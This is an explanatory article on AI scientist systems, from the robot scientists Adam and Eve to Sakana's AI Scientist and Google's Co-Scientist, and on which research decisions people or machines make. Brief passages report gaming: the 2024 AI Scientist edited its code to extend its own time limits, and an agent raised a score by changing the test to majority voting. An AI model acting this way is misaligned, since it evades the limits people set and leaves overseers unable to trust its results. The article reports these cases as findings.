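# AI scientist systems and who sets their research agendas

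## What does it mean for an AI system to set its own research agenda?

An AI scientist system is software built on language models that carries out several stages of scientific research, from proposing a hypothesis to analysing the results or writing a paper. Since 2024, companies and university groups have built systems that take machine learning research from idea to finished paper, and others that propose and interpret experiments in biology. Setting a research agenda means deciding which areas and questions to work on, and which lines of work to continue or drop. A system can do extensive research without making any of these decisions, much as a technician can run every experiment in a project someone else conceived.

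### The research cycle

Research moves in a cycle. A scientist chooses an area, such as the ecology of lakes, and a question within it, such as why algae bloom earlier in one lake than they did ten years ago. The scientist then proposes a hypothesis, which is an answer that could be false. For example, milder winters may leave more algae alive in spring. The scientist tests the hypothesis with an experiment or a set of observations, and might compare the lake with its neighbours, which had the same winters. The scientist then analyses the measurements, writes up the conclusion for other scientists, and uses the result to choose the next question. If the neighbouring lakes bloom no earlier than before, the scientist may suspect fertiliser from a new farm, or may decide that the lake is not worth another year of study.

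King (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that closing this loop makes a system an AI scientist, and that a system with a break anywhere in the loop is only a tool. King, who led the first robot scientist projects, still thinks people are better than machines at identifying questions that are important "rather than merely tractable".

### Language models, agents and scaffolds

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to perform language tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives generating, translating and summarising text as examples. On its own, the model takes in text, returns text and stops, so it can suggest experiments on lake algae but cannot run them.

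An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, divide the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome before planning again. An agent testing the winter hypothesis might download temperature records, write a program to compare them with bloom dates, get an error because two files use different date formats, and fix the program. It can do this even if nobody foresaw the error. Reid and colleagues use words like "plan" to describe output that people would call planning if a human had produced it. They do not imply that the model has understanding or intent.

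Some definitions of an agent include independence. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent as working "with little to no human oversight". The loop definition doesn't specify how much human oversight an agent has. This is useful for studying research agendas, because an agent can repeat its loop a thousand times on a task that a person chose, with a person approving every step.

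The loop needs ordinary code around the model. Reid and colleagues call the software that runs the loop the "harness" and use "scaffold" for additions such as tools and memory. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses both words for every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than model output, including the standing instructions at the start of each prompt. Human decisions can go unnoticed in the scaffold in this wider sense. One line of the instructions may name the research area, and a time limit in the code ends the work regardless of the state of the results.

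### Four decisions

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, separates three decisions: where to look, which specific question to ask there, and which finished results to show. Fujimura observes that people made the first and third decisions in the best-known earlier demonstrations. The AI Scientist, a paper-writing system from Sakana AI, works inside a subfield of machine learning that its user specifies, and the developers of its second version chose the most promising complete output to submit to a workshop. In Fujimura's own experiment, an agent chose the question, and Fujimura reported every run.

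Readers can easily underrate the effect of choosing which of a system's outputs to publish. Suppose a system writes fifty papers about lakes, forty-eight of them worthless, and a biologist publishes one of the other two. Readers of that paper will credit the system with good judgement, even though much of it was the biologist's.

Fujimura's list leaves out a fourth decision, which is when to continue a line of work, change course or stop. Other work treats this decision separately. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) describes a system, SAGA, with a "semi-pilot" mode in which the software proposes and pursues new objectives by itself while scientists review its progress and guide "continuation, termination, or pivoting". *AutoResearch AI* (2026) grades research automation by level, and at one level the AI executes much of the work while people still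 "decide whether a branch should continue". Working scientists face this decision constantly, though a system that runs once, writes one paper and shuts down never does. The decision is hard because a disappointing result may mean that the hypothesis is wrong or only that the experiment was badly built. King says higher autonomy will require, among other things, the ability to tell a failed theory from a failed experiment.

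The two terms that matter most for judging AI scientist systems, bounded assistance and sustained autonomy, are defined by who makes these four decisions and for how long. In bounded assistance, people set the goal and the limits and judge the result, but the system can still take a good deal of initiative. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, for example, both generate hypotheses and propose experiments, yet both teams intend a scientist to be in the loop at all times, according to Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026). In sustained autonomy, the system chooses its questions, pursues them over a long period and changes direction without people steering it. There is no fixed threshold in days, but a reasonable minimum is long enough for at least one line of work to finish or fail, so that the system has to decide what to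 do next. It is disputed whether original research requires anything like sustained autonomy, or whether tool AI that makes proposals and leaves all action to people would do as well.

King's six levels of autonomy help distinguish the intermediate cases. In closed-loop autonomy, a system selects and runs experiments within a question and an experimental space that people have defined. At the next level, research-programme autonomy, people set the high-level goals, resources and review points, and the system formulates its own subsidiary questions within a broad domain. The system identifies important problems for itself only at the top level, open-ended autonomy. A system at the research-programme level makes some of the decisions about questions but none of the decisions about areas, so a single label for it would be misleading.

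Many human scientists would fail parts of the strict standard for sustained autonomy. A funding agency chooses the research area, a supervisor gives a doctoral student the question, and a journal's referees influence what is published. This is a good reason to compare people and AI systems decision by decision.

### Long runs and free runs

Reports of AI research often stress how long a system worked without help. This is separate from how freely the system could choose what to study, as four hypothetical cases show.

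| | People fix the question | The system picks the question |
|---|---|---|
| **An hour** | An agent checks whether bloom dates in one lake follow winter temperatures. | An agent with the instruction "study something about lakes" picks a question, analyses public data and writes a short note. |
| **A week or longer** | An agent tries thousands of forecasting models to predict next spring's bloom in the same lake. | An agent works on lakes for months, abandons algae when the data prove too thin, takes up fish migration and settles which findings to publish. |

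The week of forecasting takes endurance but doesn't show whether the agent can choose a problem. In the free hour, the agent does choose one, but we can't tell whether it would give that problem up after a month of bad results. Of the four, only the agent that works for months and moves from algae to fish shows sustained autonomy.

AI systems already work for long periods on fixed questions. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, places an agent that runs for hours to days at the top of its scale. The human researcher supplies the idea or question, the goals, the metrics and a list of approaches already tried, then checks in occasionally to adjust priorities. The guide warns that the agent may follow an unproductive direction for too long. Letting it run longer does not fix this problem and wastes more time.

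The same caution applies to a popular measure of progress, the length of software tasks that agents can complete, expressed as the time a human professional would need. The evaluator METR tracks this measure, and Reid and colleagues reproduce it. The evaluators choose the tasks, so the steep rise since late 2024 is evidence about how well agents carry out tasks, not about whether they can set a research agenda.

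A system's freedom depends on what its designers permit as well as on what the model can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) illustrates this by giving one example agent the same question, about the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, at five levels of autonomy and changing only the user's role. A capable system may therefore appear to have little initiative because its operators restrict it. King adds that a system with open-ended autonomy may produce trivial or incorrect work, while one confined to a fixed question may make an important discovery.

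Permissions can also be measured. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that policymakers track how far AI companies have automated their research tasks and what the agents inside them can use without human approval, starting with computing power for experiments. The second measure is needed alongside a list of the questions an agent chose, because an agent that can choose any question but needs approval before using any resources to study it has little control over the agenda.

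### Adam and Eve

Machines were choosing experiments well before language models existed. Programs have done parts of scientific reasoning since the 1960s, when DENDRAL began to infer chemical structures from mass spectra. BACON later recovered algebraic laws from numerical data. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) points out that most such programs neither ran experiments nor fed results back into their own models. Adam, a laboratory robot that King's group commissioned at the end of 2005, did both.

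Adam studied yeast enzymes that biologists knew must exist but couldn't match to genes. Its software used a logical model of yeast metabolism to list the enzymes with no known gene. For each one, it searched a database for genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms, then looked for yeast genes with a similar sequence. Each match became a hypothesis that the yeast gene encodes the enzyme. The software then used the model to predict that a yeast strain without the gene would grow differently when a particular nutrient was added. The robot grew strains with and without the gene, each with and without the nutrient, and statistical programs compared the growth curves. Adam formed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses.

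All 20 had the same form. Adam could fill in the gene and the enzyme, and it had no way to ask about anything else. Sparkes and colleagues describe a mistake that came from this confinement. Adam concluded that one gene encodes a glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine, because the growth curves fitted. But the gene also has a known part in regulating metabolism through another enzyme, a kinase, and that could explain the same curves. The model of metabolism contained no kinase control, so the rival explanation lay outside anything Adam could consider. (The gene may yet prove to do both jobs.)

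Eve, which the group commissioned in 2009 and researchers rebuilt in 2026, worked on drug discovery. The original version learned a formula that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure, and used it to choose what to test next. It favoured compounds with high predicted activity, to follow up promising groups, and compounds whose activity was very uncertain, to explore neglected ones. In one demonstration, it started from a screen of 4,800 of the roughly 14,400 compounds in a library, then picked three further rounds of 96.

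*Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) is unusually clear about who did what. People built the assays, the biological tests that show whether a compound works, and defined the prediction problem, which the paper calls "the extent of human intellectual effort". They also ran some of the programs by hand between stages. Eve's main finding was that TNP-470, a compound previously investigated against cancer, strongly inhibits an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. The part of Eve that made choices had no role in this result, which came from the screening and confirmation modes, in which the robot tests a library compound by compound and retests the hits.

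Critics suggested that "laboratory assistant" would be a better name for such machines. Sparkes and colleagues concede that the robots do not work independently, but reply that assistants do not generally form hypotheses or decide how to test them. Both remarks are fair, since Adam did real scientific work in choosing hypotheses and experiments, but humans set its entire agenda.

### A test for any system

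The limits people set on Adam were easy to see because its hypotheses had only one form. A language model can generate hypotheses about almost anything, so the limits people set on it are harder to find. King wants every scientific claim from an AI scientist to carry a record that distinguishes human from machine contributions. Without one, readers have to work out from the published account what people contributed before and during the run, what the system chose, and what people selected afterwards.

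For Adam, the answers are documented. People supplied the model of yeast metabolism and the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. *Rusty C3PO*, a University of Cambridge news item on the robot, credits the biologist Stephen Oliver and a colleague with helping to develop the model and with designing the experimental format. The team also corrected the model by hand where it noticed conflicts with the database. Adam chose which pairings of gene and enzyme to test and which experiments to test them with. Afterwards the team reported the mistaken conclusion along with the good ones, and verified three of the conclusions by manual experiment. The team also decided to move from yeast enzymes to drug screening, which required a second robot.

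## How does Sakana's AI Scientist turn a topic into a paper?

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, developed The AI Scientist with researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the University of Oxford. A user gives the system a topic in machine learning, and it produces a paper and a review of that paper. The 2024 version, introduced in *The AI Scientist* (2024), runs experiments by editing a program that a person has written. The 2025 version writes its own programs, and one of its papers passed peer review at a workshop. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes both versions. The Agentic Scientist, a successor from October 2026, returns several tasks to people.

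### From a topic to a list of ideas

The system begins by filling an archive with research ideas. The 2024 version prompts a language model to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a paper" and generate a batch of ideas within the user's topic. The model gives each idea a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan and scores out of ten for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. In each later round, the model receives the archive and adds variations and extensions of the ideas in it. Lu and colleagues took this design from algorithms for open-ended search, which keep a diverse collection of candidates and derive new ones from it.

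The model then checks whether each idea is new. It writes queries for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and can refine them based on the results for up to ten rounds. It discards ideas that too closely resemble published work. The check depends on the model's search terms, so a well-known technique can pass as new if the model describes it in unusual words.

The system's freedom within the user's topic depends on what else the user supplies, which is the main difference between the two versions.

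### The 2024 version and its templates

To use the 2024 version, a person first writes a template. It contains a working program that trains a standard model on a standard dataset, and a second program that plots the results. In one example template, the first program trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The person also describes the research direction and supplies a few starting ideas.

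For each idea, the system plans up to five experiments and runs them one after another. Aider, a coding assistant based on a language model, makes the code changes. If the program crashes, Aider receives the error message and can try up to four more times. Each experiment may run for two hours, but *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2024 version sometimes edited its code to extend its own time limits. After each experiment, the system writes notes in a journal, which guide the next experiment and later supply the material for the paper.

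The system writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template section by section. It searches the literature for up to 20 rounds to find works to cite, writes a justification for each, and corrects formatting errors until the document compiles.

The template restricts the research because every idea has to be a change to the program the person wrote, using the data that person chose. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, independently tested the 2024 version with only one dataset in the template. The system's own reviewer then criticised the resulting papers for relying on a single small dataset.

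Beel and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. They chose the topic, which was recommendation algorithms that consume less energy. A bachelor's student spent about 15 hours writing the template, which trains a simple film recommender. The system added ten ideas to the two that the researchers had supplied, and tried to carry out all twelve. Coding errors stopped five experiments. The other seven produced manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. Some had more obvious gaps, including a section that contained only the placeholder "Conclusions Here".

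The novelty check also failed. It passed all twelve ideas, including micro-batching, a familiar way of training on small groups of examples, and e-fold cross-validation, which Beel and colleagues had themselves published in 2024. Cross-validation tests a model by repeatedly training it on part of the data and checking it on the rest, and the e-fold method adjusts the number of repetitions to save energy. The system then wrote a paper about e-fold cross-validation without citing any of the existing papers on it, although they were on Semantic Scholar under that name. The experiment was meant to compare several numbers of repetitions, but the code always used two, and the system never reran the ordinary method as a baseline. The manuscript still presented e-fold as superior, a result that the method's design rules out.

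Beel and colleagues compare the output to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate in a hurry, but they were impressed by how little it cost. The seven manuscripts took $42 in model fees and about 25 hours of human work, or 3.5 hours each. Their evaluation covers a single topic, dataset and template, and a model that is now very old, so its failure counts are weak evidence about current systems. Its point about templates is less dated, because it concerns who had made the choices before the system started. Sakana appears not to have replied directly, though Lange and colleagues list the evaluation among their references. The 2025 version, released two months after the evaluation, removed templates.

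### Tree search in the 2025 version

In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) call the 2024 version's experiments short-sighted. Each change to the code built on the one before, so an early mistake or a dull direction affected everything after it. The new version starts from a proposal resembling a paper's abstract, searches the literature while forming the idea, and writes the first program from scratch. It can download datasets from Hugging Face, a public repository, and it uses a tree search to explore many versions of an experiment in parallel.

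A small example shows how the tree grows. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network will recognise handwritten digits by their shape if training slows down the parts of it that pick up colour. The system writes three programs to test this and runs them at the same time:

- Program A crashes.
- Program B runs, but a model that can read images finds that the graph has no labels.
- Program C runs and produces a clear graph.

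The system marks A and B as buggy. It then picks several programs to extend. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy one and uses the stored error message to attempt a repair, so A might lead to a corrected copy, A1. Otherwise it picks a working program and tries to improve it, which might turn C into C1. When there are several working programs, a language model chooses among them based on their measured performance, how their training progressed and the quality of their graphs. The programs form a tree, with each new program linked to the one it came from. If C1 is worse than C, the system can return to C and try a different change.

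The hypothesis in this example simplifies one that the system tested. In the run that Lu and colleagues illustrate, the system built a set of digits whose colours revealed the answer, fixed a crash during training, tuned the strength of the suppression and extended the test to photographs of faces and birds.

The system runs four such searches in sequence. It gets a basic version of the experiment working, tunes settings such as the learning rate, runs the main experiments, and then varies or removes components to see how much each contributes. After each search, a language model selects the best program as the starting point for the next, and the system drops the other branches. It also repeats the selected experiments with different random seeds so the paper can report an average and a spread. A full run takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

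Tree search gives the system some control over which programs to keep developing and when to drop them, but people wrote the rules that end each stage. The opening stage ends when a prototype works, and the tuning stage ends when training has settled and the program runs on at least two datasets. The last two stages end when the computing budget runs out. None of these rules ends a run because the hypothesis looks poor or another question looks better, so the system uses up its budget and writes the paper even after disappointing early results.

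People also decide what happens after the paper. Jeff Clune, one of the system's developers, imagines communities of AI agents in which "each new discovery could build on the system's own prior discoveries". He says in UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) that this needs additional research.

### The automated reviewer

In the last step of the pipeline, Sakana's Automated Reviewer reviews the paper. It runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and follows the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It writes five separate reviews, each with scores, strengths, weaknesses and a recommendation. In a further call, the model acts as the area chair, the person who weighs the reviews at a conference, and makes a decision.

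Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on papers submitted to another leading conference, ICLR, which publishes its accept and reject decisions. They used one set of papers from 2017 to 2024, which the model might have seen in training, and another from 2025, which it could not have seen. For comparison with human reviewers, they used a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two independent committees judged about a tenth of the submissions. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of how often the reviewer accepts papers that the conference accepted and how often it rejects papers that the conference rejected. Random guessing would score about 50%.

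| | Balanced accuracy | Share of rejected papers that it accepts | Share of accepted papers that it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human committee (NeurIPS 2021)** | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| **Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers** | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| **Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers** | 66% | 52% | 17% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs on a par with people. Its balanced accuracy is similar to theirs, but it makes the opposite kind of error. The human committees were strict and rejected half of the papers that the other committee had accepted, while the Automated Reviewer is lenient and accepts about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. This leniency matters a good deal if the reviewer is used to filter machine-written papers, since most of them may deserve rejection. Lu and colleagues also note that the comparison is inexact because the two conferences receive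 different papers.

The strictness of such a reviewer can vary a lot between versions. Beel and colleagues gave the 2024 version's reviewer ten papers written by humans, five of which had been accepted at conferences. It rejected nine and accepted one, which human reviewers had rejected. It also rejected all seven of the system's own manuscripts, but missed their most serious faults.

In the *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues use the reviewer mainly to compare language models. They ran The AI Scientist with models from GPT-4 up to Gemini 2.5 and had the reviewer score the papers. Newer models produced higher-scoring papers, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. On average, papers from the most recent models scored close to the borderline for workshop acceptance. Scores also rose when the tree search could run more experiments. Sakana AI calls the trend across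 models a "scaling law" and therefore expects future versions to be much more capable.

Lange and colleagues provide some evidence that the reviewer doesn't simply reward better prose. They took 70 runs of The Agentic Scientist on five tasks and ranked the runs on each task by the final program's performance and by the reviewer's score. The two rankings had a moderate correlation of 0.44, though on one task they were almost unrelated. They still treat the score as a stand-in for quality, and warn that a system could learn to satisfy the reviewer without doing better science. People had set the topics, so the rising scores show that newer models write better papers on a given topic, not that they would choose better topics.

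### The workshop trial

In 2025 the developers submitted three of the system's papers to I Can't Believe It's Not Better, an ICLR workshop on negative results and unexpected failures in deep learning. The organisers and the conference's leadership agreed to the trial, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved it. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones.

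Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) gives a brief account of the human part: the team "merely gave it the broad topic" and picked three papers. The technical report by Yamada and colleagues, which followed soon after, shows that people intervened at more points:

1. The team prompted the system with the workshop's theme, taken from its website, and got about twenty ideas.
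2. To get more applied work, they changed the prompt to ask about fields such as finance, agriculture and public health. This produced about twenty more.
3. They chose three ideas, two from the original batch and one from the applied batch, for their fit with the workshop and their potential interest.
4. The system carried out each idea several times, with a different random seed each time, and wrote a complete manuscript in every run.
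5. The team read the manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea. They checked, among other things, that the code did what the idea called for.

Nobody edited the ideas, the code or the text. The developers argue that the selection did not affect the content, since the same three papers would have existed without it as part of a larger set. Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor who looks over many students' work and decides what is ready to submit. The comparison is fair, but such a professor exercises scientific judgement. People chose the area, narrowed about forty questions to three, and selected which results to show. Between those steps, the system turned a chosen question into a manuscript on its own.

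One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions and above the average acceptance threshold. The other two did not reach the threshold. The team had arranged beforehand to withdraw any successful paper, because researchers had not yet agreed on whether AI-generated work belongs in the scientific record. Because the paper was withdrawn, the organisers never carried out the meta-review, the final step at which they could have rejected it, but they said they would very likely have accepted it.

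The successful paper reports a negative result on compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, as when someone who knows how to add and multiply works out an unfamiliar sum. The system's hypothesis was that a network would do better at this if training penalised large changes in its internal representations from one step of the input to the next. The system tested the penalty on artificial arithmetic expressions, where it brought no significant improvement and sometimes made learning worse. The original plan also included standard language datasets and machine translation, but neither appears in the final paper.

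The reviewers liked the clear account of a negative result, but asked for a better explanation of why the penalty should have worked and for tests on other kinds of network. The developers found worse problems when they examined the code. About 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which undermines any claim about generalisation. The text was also unclear about which part of the network the penalty applied to, and one figure contradicted the conclusion drawn from it. Neither of the two reviews the team had permission to publish mentions the overlap. An audit presented in the talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* also found AI scientist systems using test data in training, so this was probably not an isolated error.

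The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference, and the developers judged that none of the three papers met the conference's standard. The workshop's focus on negative results also suited a system whose ideas often fail, although Sakana reasonably replies that science needs more places to publish such results. Yamada and colleagues tested whether the system could produce at least one paper that survived review, not how often it would, so the trial gives no success rate. It did show that by early 2025 a system could do everything between an idea and a passable workshop paper without a person writing or editing the text. Models have improved greatly since then, so the quality of those papers is a poor guide to what such a system could write today.

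### The Agentic Scientist

Sakana's next version, the Agentic Scientist, came when much stronger models were available. It can run by itself, but Lange and colleagues present it mainly as a system for people to steer. They argue that fully autonomous research agents have a limited "ideation radius", meaning their ideas stay close to the starting point, and are prone to short-sighted hill-climbing, in which an agent makes a small change, keeps it if the score goes up, and repeats. Such an agent may end up doing little more than adjusting settings.

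Their own experiments give some support to this. In one, the system had to improve a program that trains a language model to solve mathematics problems. It raised accuracy on unseen problems from 47.8% to as much as 68%, but mostly by combining techniques from recent papers. Adding more agents did not broaden the search much either. Four agents working in parallel did no better than two, and Lange and colleagues suspect that larger groups settle on similar small improvements.

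In another experiment, the system did more than tune an existing method. It received a paper and code for a method that converts a long document into small add-on modules for a language model, one for each part of the document. The method struggled when a document held several facts, because the modules interfered with one another. Redesigning the network or changing the training objective hardly helped. The system then proposed choosing the module according to the question, and eventually raised accuracy from about 50% to 98% on an artificial retrieval test. People had still chosen the paper, the test and the score.

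The narrow range of ideas may come partly from the set-up. The Agentic Scientist replaces an agent's best program only with one that scores strictly higher, which works against any idea that lowers the score before raising it. Lange and colleagues don't separate this effect from the limits of the models, and they acknowledge that their evaluations don't yet measure how novel an idea is.

The researchers give people back the job of writing what they call the research contract. It consists of the task, the programs that score the results, and the rubrics, which are lists of conditions that an experiment must satisfy. People also have to audit the results, because agents can exploit whatever the contract leaves out. In two of three runs of the mathematics experiment, one agent changed the test by letting the model answer each question several times and take a majority vote. This raised the score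 without improving the training. No rubric covered this, and the researchers found it only when they checked by hand.

Their paper for ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, is an example of this arrangement. The researchers chose the subject, a little-known way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. They also picked the benchmarks and wrote rubrics that ruled out hidden uses of backpropagation. Within those limits, the system devised a way to extend the technique from two categories to many, ran the experiments and drafted the manuscript. The researchers then applied the best version to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, and set up the new test environments.

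Before submitting the paper, they checked the code and every reference, removed citations that did not support the text, and changed a claim that their method "significantly exceeds" a rival to say that the two were on a par. They added 664 words to the manuscript of about 3,800 words and deleted 405. The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject, and the conference accepted the paper as a talk.

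In this project, people chose the area, the question and the paper to submit, and they also decided to change direction. Lange and colleagues see a use for both ways of working, because autonomous runs can screen many directions cheaply and researchers can then develop the promising ones into results they have verified. Even autonomous runs need a starting task. A person still writes a short brief, from which the system can draft the task if the problem is simple. On larger problems, it may fail to produce a usable program and a matching test.

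## How does Google's Co-Scientist produce hypotheses, and who chooses the goal?

Co-Scientist is a Google system that proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) introduced it as a "virtual scientific collaborator". The AI Scientist can run its own experiments because they are computer programs, but Co-Scientist leaves them to people because it has mostly worked on biomedical questions, which need living cells and a laboratory.

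Two papers describe the system in detail. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) is a preprint on the first version. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) is the current account, published in *Nature* in May 2026 alongside a paper on FutureHouse's Robin. Both versions ran mainly on Google's Gemini 2.0 models, so the *Nature* paper does not test a much stronger system, but it adds tests of individual components, more leukaemia experiments and figures for the time experts spent.

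### From a goal to a list of hypotheses

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language. The goal can be a single sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached, and it can include limits, such as the techniques a laboratory has available. The system turns the goal into criteria, such as novelty and feasibility, which it later uses to judge its hypotheses. A supervisor agent divides the computing work among six kinds of agent and decides when to stop. During the run, the scientist can revise the goal, review hypotheses or add new ones.

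At the end, the scientist receives a ranked list of hypotheses with reasons, citations and proposed experiments. The scientist also gets an overview with suggested wider research directions and the names of experts who could review the ideas.

All six agents use the same underlying model with different instructions. The Generation agent goes first, searching the web for papers, summarising them and building hypotheses on the summary. It can also simulate a debate among experts, or look for a chain of assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were all true.

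Co-Scientist's Reflection agent reviews its hypotheses. A quick first review discards ideas that are plainly wrong or already known. The rest get a full review with a literature search, and a further check splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and examines each separately. An error in a central assumption can invalidate the hypothesis, but the agent treats errors in minor ones as repairable.

The literature search makes the agent much better at recognizing ideas that aren't new. In one test, Gottweis and colleagues had the agent review ideas from biology papers that were already public, so none of the ideas was new. The agent gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. The AI Scientist's novelty check also used a search, but still passed well-known techniques as new. Co-Scientist relies on open-access literature, so it could mistake an idea from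 a paywalled paper for a new one.

The Ranking agent compares the reviewed hypotheses in a tournament. The best ones go to the Evolution agent, which combines them, simplifies them, repairs their weak points or creates new ones that deliberately differ from them. Each revision enters the tournament as a new competitor and never overwrites the original, so a bad revision cannot replace a good hypothesis.

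The Proximity agent maps how similar the hypotheses are to one another. The Ranking agent uses this map to pair similar ideas, and it also helps the system remove duplicates.

The Meta-review agent reads the reviews and debates, summarises the faults that recur, and adds the summary to the other agents' instructions for the next round. Suppose the goal is a drug for a brain disease, and nine in ten reviews point out that a candidate cannot pass from the blood into the brain. The summary then includes an instruction to check for this in every later review. The model does not change, because the feedback is only extra text in its prompt. The Meta-review agent also writes the final overview.

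### The tournament

Co-Scientist's tournament ranks hypotheses using Elo ratings, which come from chess. A hypothesis's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is a surprise. A language model decides which hypothesis wins. It simulates a scientific debate over several turns to compare highly ranked hypotheses, but makes a single comparison for lower-ranked ones to save computing time.

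Every new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200. If a hypothesis has rating *a* and its opponent has rating *b*, the standard Elo formula for its expected score is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

After the match, its rating becomes:

new rating = a + K × (S − E)

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far a single match can move a rating. Chess organisations often use a K of 32 or less.

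If a new hypothesis rated 1,200 is matched against an established one rated 1,400, the 200-point difference gives E = 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24, so the new hypothesis should win about one match in four. If it wins and K is 32, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points. Its rating rises to 1,224 and its opponent's falls to 1,376. If it loses, it drops only about 8 points, because a loss was the likely result.

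A high rating therefore means that a language model tends to judge the hypothesis better than the others in its pool, and one hypothesis will rank first even if all of them are false.

### Do ratings track correctness?

To test whether Elo ratings track correctness, Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist questions from GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They treated each question as a research goal and grouped the system's answers by Elo rating. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time.

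This is good evidence that the tournament can pick out correct answers to questions with known answers, but research hypotheses are harder to judge. To test this more closely, the team built 200 examples from biology preprints that appeared after the model's training data ended, and asked the system to rediscover each paper's hypothesis. They measured how well the scores in the system's reviews separated correct ideas from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reviews reached 0.521, and reviews that used the Meta-review agent's feedback reached 0.597. These results are for review scores rather than Elo ratings, but they suggest that the system has much more trouble recognising a correct hypothesis when it has no list of options to choose from.

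Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from late in a run also had higher ratings than early ones. This rise could partly reflect better science and partly come from the feedback loop. The system writes later hypotheses with a summary of earlier criticism in its instructions, so it may be learning to produce what its own judge rates highly. Gottweis and colleagues warn that the rating may favour qualities that scientists do not value.

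The same caution applies to the comparison with human experts, because Co-Scientist's own tournament scored it. Seven biomedical researchers wrote 15 difficult goals and gave their best guess for each. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually scored higher than these guesses.

On 11 of the goals, the experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems without knowing which system had produced each one. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ordering would average 2.5, so the experts' preference was slight. Larger studies have since compared machine-generated ideas with those of human researchers.

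### Drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia

The first laboratory case concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The research team chose the disease and the task, which was to find new uses for existing drugs. According to Gottweis and colleagues, an expert clinician needed less than an hour to write the initial prompt, and choosing drug candidates to test in the laboratory took about three hours.

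In the first round, oncologists chose five of the system's 30 top-ranked drug candidates. Laboratory researchers then tested each drug on leukaemia cells at a range of concentrations and measured how many cells survived. Three of the five drugs worked: binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin. Binimetinib's IC50, the concentration that halves cell survival, was as low as 2 nanomolar, and the drug was much weaker against cells that were not leukaemic.

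An earlier clinical trial had tested binimetinib for this disease and found limited benefit in heavily pretreated patients whose cancer had a particular kind of mutation. Co-Scientist suggested giving the drug to newly diagnosed patients instead. In a later analysis of clinical factors, however, it recommended binimetinib for frail, heavily pretreated patients, a group similar to the one in the trial, because the drug avoids a common interaction with antifungal medicines.

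The goal of the second round was to find drugs with no earlier evidence that they worked against this leukaemia. Experts reviewed the system's list and selected nanvuranlat, leflunomide and KIRA6. Only KIRA6 had a marked effect. The *Nature* paper adds data from another leukaemia cell line and a control line, which changes the interpretation of the first results.

| Cells | KIRA6 IC50, 2025 preprint | KIRA6 IC50, 2026 *Nature* paper |
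|---|---|---|
| **KG-1 (KG-1a in 2026), leukaemia** | 13 nM | 10 nM |
| **NOMO-1, leukaemia** | not reported | 144 nM |
| **TK6, control without leukaemia** | not reported | 180 nM |
| **HL-60, leukaemia** | 817 nM | 870 nM |
| **MOLM-13, leukaemia** | 517 nM | 1,750 nM |

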